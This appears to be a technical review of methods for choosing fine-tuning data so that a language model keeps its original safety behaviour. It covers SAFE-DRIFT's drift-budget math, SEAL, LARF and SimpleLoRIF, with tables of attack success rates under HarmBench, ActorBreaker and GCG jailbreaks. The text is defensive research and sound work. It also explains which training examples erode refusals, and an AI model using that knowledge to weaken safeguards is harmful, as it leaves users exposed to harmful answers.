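Let g be the gradient of the average loss on a small set of target examples, which show what the model should learn. A small parameter change Δ lowers that loss by about −g·Δ, the first-order gain.

Drift is the KL divergence from the original model on a set of reference prompts. It is zero when Δ is zero and never negative, so it has no first-order term. For small changes it is about

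½ Δᵀ F Δ

where F is the Fisher information, calculated from the original model's own responses to the reference prompts.

The ideal change maximizes −g·Δ under two limits:

½ Δᵀ F Δ ≤ ρ and ‖Δ‖ ≤ ε

The developer chooses the drift budget ρ. The length limit ε keeps the change small enough for the approximations to hold. When both limits matter, the best change satisfies

g + σFΔ + 2μΔ = 0

where σ and μ are positive constants, one for each limit. Writing α for 2μ/σ gives

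Δ = −(1/σ)(F + αI)⁻¹ g

where I is the identity matrix. In a direction where F has the value λ, this formula divides the gradient by λ + α, so the step shrinks most where the reference behavior is most sensitive. A tighter budget means a smaller α.

In a two-parameter model with g = (1, 1) and F = diag(9, 0), both parameters help the task equally, but only the first affects the reference behavior. With α = 1, (F + αI)⁻¹ g is (1/10, 1), so the step goes almost entirely along the second parameter. The table compares steps of equal length and gives their gain and drift as percentages of the plain gradient step's.

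| α | Step, scaled to length 1 | Gain | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited (plain gradient step) | (−0.71, −0.71) | 100% | 100% |
| 9 | (−0.45, −0.89) | 95% | 40% |
| 1 | (−0.10, −1.00) | 77% | 2% |
| 0.1 | (−0.01, −1.00) | 71% | 0.02% |

Shortening the plain step until its drift fell to 2% would keep only 14% of the gain. Changing the step's direction therefore gives a much better tradeoff between gain and drift here than lowering the learning rate.

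When g = (1, 0), every value of α gives the same direction, so the only way to reduce drift is to take a shorter step. Jung and colleagues call this overlap between the task's gradient and the sensitive directions entanglement. A developer who wants a model to answer drug-dose questions it now refuses would probably encounter it, because the responses that need to change resemble refusals the model should keep.

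### From the ideal step to a set of examples

Training on a set of S examples moves the parameters by roughly

−(η/S) P Σ_i g_i

where P stands for the rescaling done by an optimizer such as Adam. SAFE-DRIFT looks for the set whose combined movement is closest to the ideal step. It measures distance with F + αI, so that errors in sensitive directions count for more.

Comparing every possible set would take far too long, so the program shortlists the examples that individually best match the ideal step. It then builds the set one example at a time, each time adding the one that brings the combined movement closest to that step.

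Suppose the ideal step is −(0.1, 1), the learning rate is 1, and the program must pick two of three examples with gradients A = (1, 1), B = (0, 1) and C = (−0.8, 1). A and C are the best pair because their gradients average exactly (0.1, 1), although either alone would cause a lot of drift. The program would pick B first, as the best single match, and then add A, giving an average of (0.5, 1). Selecting a set can benefit from side effects that cancel, but a search that adds one example at a time will not always find the best combination.

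In this scheme, the size of an example's gradient does not determine how much drift it causes. With the F above, an example with gradient (0, 4) causes no drift, while one with gradient (1, 0) moves the model only in the sensitive direction. Median-gradient selection could easily drop the first example and keep the second.

F is far too large to compute in full for a real model, so the researchers keep only its 64 to 512 leading directions and add 16 to 128 more to represent the task. The selection step ignores the drift that occurs in all other directions.

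### LESS and the unlimited budget

With no limit on drift, the ideal step is the plain gradient step, −εg/‖g‖. LESS follows this principle by ranking examples by the cosine similarity between their compressed LoRA gradients and the target gradient. It targets the same direction but does not necessarily select the same examples, because it scores each example separately and ignores the size of its gradient.

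The budget ρ therefore determines how to balance favoring the examples that teach the most against holding back those that disturb old behavior. A large gradient makes an example a better choice under a loose budget to the extent that it points toward the task, but a worse choice under a tight budget to the extent that it changes the reference responses. Once a developer has g and F, a calculation like the one in the table shows, before any fine-tuning, how much gain they would give up under each budget.

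### Results in four settings

Jung and colleagues tested SAFE-DRIFT on 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 models, using LoRA and three random seeds. Each setting had a pool of training data, a small target set and one or more reference benchmarks. The table gives the change from the original model in points and the share of the pool that each method kept. The aim for the stereotype score was a change close to zero.

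| Setting | Measure | Random | LESS | SAFE-DRIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, 15% kept | Task: Python problems | +13.6 | +11.6 | +13.2 |
| | Reference: stereotype score (StereoSet) | +0.5 | +1.0 | +0.1 |
| Medicine, 25% kept | Task: exam questions (MedQA) | +3.3 | +2.1 | +1.5 |
| | Reference: TruthfulQA | −6.9 | −6.2 | −3.8 |
| | Reference: social bias questions (BBQ) | −2.6 | +1.4 | +0.7 |
| Emotional support, 10% kept | Task: overlap with reference replies | +4.7 | +5.3 | +3.9 |
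| | Reference: GSM8K | +6.4 | +7.2 | +8.4 |
| Instructions, 5% kept | Task: IFEval | +3.5 | +2.2 | +4.1 |
| | Reference: MMLU | −0.8 | +0.5 | +0.5 |

The medical setting shows the trade-off most clearly. SAFE-DRIFT lost 3.8 points on TruthfulQA instead of 6 to 8, but it also gained less on the medical exam than any other method. Entanglement was high there, with 77% of the candidate examples agreeing with the task gradient both inside and outside the sensitive directions. The figure was 8% in the emotional support setting, where training improved the reference scores under every method, so there was little loss to prevent.

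The other differences are less convincing. The stereotype scores varied about as much between seeds as between methods. Random selection did better on the task than SAFE-DRIFT in three of the four settings, and the difference in the fourth is smaller than the spread between seeds. SAFE-DRIFT's medical gain also varies between experiments, from 1.5 points in the main results to 3.4 in a comparison with other safeguards and 9.0 in a later test with the same two reference benchmarks.

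StereoSet and BBQ measure social bias and TruthfulQA measures truthfulness, which are safety concerns in a broad sense. GSM8K and MMLU measure ability. No reference set tests refusals, and the coding and instruction settings start from base models. Preserving a behavior also doesn't make it safe. The original coding model favored the stereotyped sentence in 64.9% of cases, and the goal was to keep that rate unchanged.

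### Predicted drift and measured drift

SAFE-DRIFT controls predicted drift, which it calculates from F. When Jung and colleagues varied the budget and other settings, predicted drift had a rank correlation with measured KL divergence of 0.967 on the medical task and 0.670 on the emotional support task. A developer tuning SAFE-DRIFT on one task can therefore expect lower predicted drift to mean less actual drift, though less reliably on the emotional support task than on the medical one.

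Predicted drift is a poor way to compare SAFE-DRIFT with other methods. For the 7-billion-parameter model in the coding setting, SAFE-DRIFT's predicted drift was about 20 times lower than LESS's, but its measured KL divergence was higher, at 0.0127 compared with 0.0098 for LESS and 0.0106 for random selection. Across five models from two families, SAFE-DRIFT always had the lowest predicted drift, but it had or tied for the lowest measured drift on only two models.

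We would expect this if the program minimizes an imperfect estimate. It favors examples that are safe by that estimate, including some whose drift lies in directions the estimate omits. The estimate also covers only one training step, while training takes many. The coding budget was 0.00001, more than a thousand times smaller than the divergence after training, so ρ can be used to adjust drift but doesn't guarantee a limit on it. Jung and colleagues recommend choosing ρ by measuring drift on a validation set.

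Part of the reduction in drift comes from training on less data. Compared with training on the whole coding pool, SAFE-DRIFT lowered the KL divergence by 39% on the 7-billion-parameter model, and a random sample of the same size lowered it by 49%.

### Replay and KL penalties

In the coding setting, the researchers also tried replay (also called rehearsal) by adding StereoSet examples to the sets chosen by LESS and two other methods. With 10% replay, LESS gained only 2.2 points on Python problems and had a KL divergence of 0.0152. SAFE-DRIFT achieved a larger gain and a lower KL divergence without replay.

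That comparison is not a fair test of replay. Without the added examples, LESS produced less drift and a much larger coding gain, so the replay itself did harm. This is probably because the replayed data contained equal numbers of stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences, whereas the original model preferred the stereotyped ones. Training on an even mix teaches the model a new preference instead of preserving the old one. A better test would replay the original model's own responses.

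Penalizing KL divergence on the reference data during training was a stronger competing method. The next table shows the medical setting and includes Prismatic Synthesis, which selects examples with varied gradients.

| Method | Change on task | Change on reference benchmarks | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| LESS with penalty | +2.1 | +0.7 | 1.97 |
| Prismatic Synthesis with penalty | +3.0 | +0.9 | 1.53 |
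| SAFE-DRIFT, no penalty | +3.4 | −3.5 | 4.00 |

SAFE-DRIFT's 0.4-point gain on the task is well within the noise, and its drift was more than twice as large. Someone who already has reference data should probably try the penalty before using computation to select data. The choice of prompts may matter, since a KL penalty hardly reduced attack success in Bach and colleagues' experiments.

SAFE-DRIFT also requires a lot of computation. Like LESS, it needs a gradient for every candidate example, and selection accounted for 83% to 99% of the combined computation for selection and training. Judging by the computation used in the random runs, selecting the coding data took slightly more than training on the entire pool. In the medical and emotional support settings, it took about ten times more. The method can't be justified as a way to train faster unless the developer reuses the gradients for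 several tasks.

### SEAL: learning which examples conflict with safe data

The remaining methods ask only whether an example is likely to weaken safety and leave its value for the task aside. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *SEAL*, give every training example an adjustable weight w_i and solve two nested problems:

minimize over w: the average loss on safe data of the model θ*(w)

where θ*(w) minimizes Σ_i w_i L_i(θ)

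The inner problem is to fine-tune a model on the weighted data. The outer problem is to adjust the weights so that the resulting model also fits a separate set of safe examples. In practice, the program trains two copies of the model together, one on both datasets and the other on the weighted training data alone. If an example has a loss of 2.0 on the first copy and 1.2 on the second, fitting the safe data has made that example harder to fit, so the program lowers its weight. The developer then fine-tunes on the examples with the highest weights.

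To save memory, Shen and colleagues ran their experiments without the second copy, assuming it could fit every example almost perfectly. The update then depends only on the first copy's loss, and the examples with the highest losses lose weight fastest. In this form, SEAL is partly a filter against hard examples. It could lower the weight of the shop's correct "45 days" because of its high loss, just as it could for a harmful answer.

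SEAL's main test, like that of TOSS, mixed 90,000 ordinary examples with 22,000 potentially unsafe ones. The "safe" dataset was another 112,000 examples from the same source as the ordinary ones, so the selector mostly had to tell two sources apart. GPT-4 compared each model's responses with those of a model trained on the full mixture. On harmful requests, it preferred the SEAL version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct 69.3% of the time, compared with 56.3% for a version trained on a random selection of the same size. Keeping all the data and adding 2% to 3% more safety instructions gave 64.5%. On Merlinite-7B, the added instructions did slightly better than SEAL (62.9% versus 61.5%).

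SEAL's advantage over random selection depended on how much data was kept. With 80% of the data, SEAL improved Merlinite's safety win rate by 16 to 19 points over training on the full dataset, compared with 5 points for random selection. With 20%, both methods improved it by about 15 points. Training the selector took 14 to 20 hours, while fine-tuning on the full dataset took 16.

When all the training data was benign, SEAL made little difference. Its win rate on harmful requests was 52.6%, slightly below the 53.5% for random selection. SEAL is therefore better suited to removing openly unsafe examples from a mixed dataset than to preventing the drift caused by benign ones.

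### LARF: comparing internal states

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering*, don't use gradients. Their method, LARF, first looks for the layer that most affects refusals. It scales each layer's weights up and down by 10% or 20% and counts how many of 110 harmless but dangerous-sounding requests the model refuses. In Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, this was the 13th layer.

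At that layer, the program compares each training example with the average internal states for refusals and for harmful answers, much as DataRx does. Both averages come from the same 100 harmful requests, and a high score means the example is closer to the harmful answers.

To test the ranking, Li and colleagues fine-tuned models on the 1,000 examples with the highest scores and, separately, on the 1,000 with the lowest. The table gives the attack success rate on HarmBench.

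| Model and data | Before | Random 1,000 | Highest scores | Lowest scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, Alpaca | 9.5% | 15.0% | 35.5% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3 8B, Dolly | 9.5% | 39.3% | 78.5% | 5.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Alpaca | 3.5% | 18.5% | 39.0% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Dolly | 3.5% | 51.0% | 85.0% | 1.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Alpaca | 6.0% | 11.0% | 31.0% | 0.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Dolly | 6.0% | 36.0% | 86.5% | 9.5% |

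The ranking separates harmful from harmless sets very well, but using it as a filter helped much less. A more realistic test started with 10,000 examples of code, medical questions or math and removed the 2,000 with the highest scores. Compared with removing 2,000 at random, this lowered the attack success rate by an average of 2.7 points across nine combinations of model and data. The reduction reached 6 points on code but never exceeded 1 point on math. Filtered models still answered between 10% and 32% of the harmful requests, and their task scores hardly changed. Removing the worst fifth leaves the middle of the ranking in the training data, while the first test trained only on the safest end.

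The 1,000 Alpaca examples that LARF ranked riskiest for Llama 3.1 had answers averaging 349 tokens, compared with 138 for the whole dataset, and 872 of them were written as lists. On Dolly, the answers it ranked least risky averaged only 14 to 19 tokens, close in length to the high-gradient answers that did the most harm in Bach and colleagues' selection experiment on the same dataset. If both results hold, answer length alone cannot predict drift. Some of LARF's apparent safety may still come from very short answers, and comparing sets matched for length would show how much.

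The method is attractive mainly because it needs little compute. Scoring Alpaca took half an hour on one GPU, while SEAL took six hours on eight. However, the paper's safety comparison with SEAL is not reliable, because all 18 SEAL results in the table for the highest-ranked examples are repeated unchanged in the table for the lowest-ranked ones.

### SimpleLoRIF: gradient filtering at scale

Reddy and colleagues used SimpleLoRIF, the gradient filter described earlier, to remove a fifth of Tülu 3. The filter reduces each layer's gradient to 64 numbers. In a test, using only the last four blocks preserved most of the signal and took 92% less time than using the whole network.

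The comparison with filtering by content is the most useful new evidence. To filter by content, the researchers had an 8-billion-parameter model rate the safety of every example, then removed the fifth rated least safe. The table shows attack success rates for ActorBreaker, a method that leads a model toward a harmful answer over several turns of innocent-looking questions.

| Model | All data | Random fifth removed | Content filter | SimpleLoRIF |
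|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 43.0% | 41.7% | 39.7% | 36.3% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 42.7% | 43.3% | 41.7% | 39.7% |
| Olmo 2 1B | 47.0% | 46.0% | 45.7% | 43.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41.7% | 43.7% | 43.3% | 37.7% |

SimpleLoRIF had the lowest rate in every row, 2.0 to 5.6 points below the content filter. It also led on the GCG attack, by 10 points for Qwen but by less than 2 for the larger Llama. These gains are modest but consistent, and scores on general knowledge, code and math stayed close to those from training on all the data. The reduction of "up to 22%" in the abstract is relative, not in percentage points.

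SimpleLoRIF compares examples only with unsafe responses, which probably explains why it also removed some refusals. LARF subtracts similarity to refusals of the same requests, which is meant to cancel the effect of subject matter. But an older gradient method from He and colleagues also uses this subtraction, and it did worse than SimpleLoRIF on both attacks for all four models, so the subtraction is not enough by itself. A developer can avoid removing known refusals by exempting them from the filter.

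The removed examples also suggest that risk is not the same as difficulty. The filter removed 19% of a set of grade-school math problems but only 8% of NuminaMath, whose problems are generally harder. Within NuminaMath, failed attempts to run code were 1.7 times as common among the removed examples as among the kept ones. Reddy and colleagues call these patterns suggestive, and no one has yet tested them by training models with and without such examples.

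### What each method needs

| Method | Safety data | Work before fine-tuning | Weighs value for the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| LESS | None | A gradient for every example | Yes |
| SAFE-DRIFT | Prompts for each behavior to preserve | A gradient for every example and reference prompt | Yes |
| SEAL | A large set of safe examples | Training a selector | Only indirectly |
| LARF | 100 harmful requests with two answers each, plus 110 harmless requests | Reading internal states, without gradients | No |
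| SimpleLoRIF | Unsafe responses, about 43,000 in the test | Compressed gradients from a small model | No |

Selecting examples by gradient size or loss cannot distinguish those that teach a new fact from those that teach a harmful habit, but unlike the last four methods, it requires no safety data.

For most developers, LARF is the easiest of these methods to try, because 100 harmful requests are not hard to find and the scoring is quick. The flagged examples need review before deletion, since LARF does not account for which ones the task depends on. SimpleLoRIF makes more sense for very large datasets. Anyone training on Tülu 3 can skip the computation, because Reddy and colleagues released the filtered version.

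SAFE-DRIFT could in principle protect refusals too. The reference prompts would be harmful requests, and the model would supply its own refusals, so nobody would need to write safe answers. Guo and colleagues found that refusals depend on relatively few directions, which suggests that a small approximation of F might capture them well. An experiment to test this should compare SAFE-DRIFT with random selection, LARF and a KL penalty on the same prompts, all at the same task score. It should count both harmful answers and refusals of harmless requests. It should also recalculate F and the gradients partway through training, because curvature can make later steps move in directions that the first step avoided.
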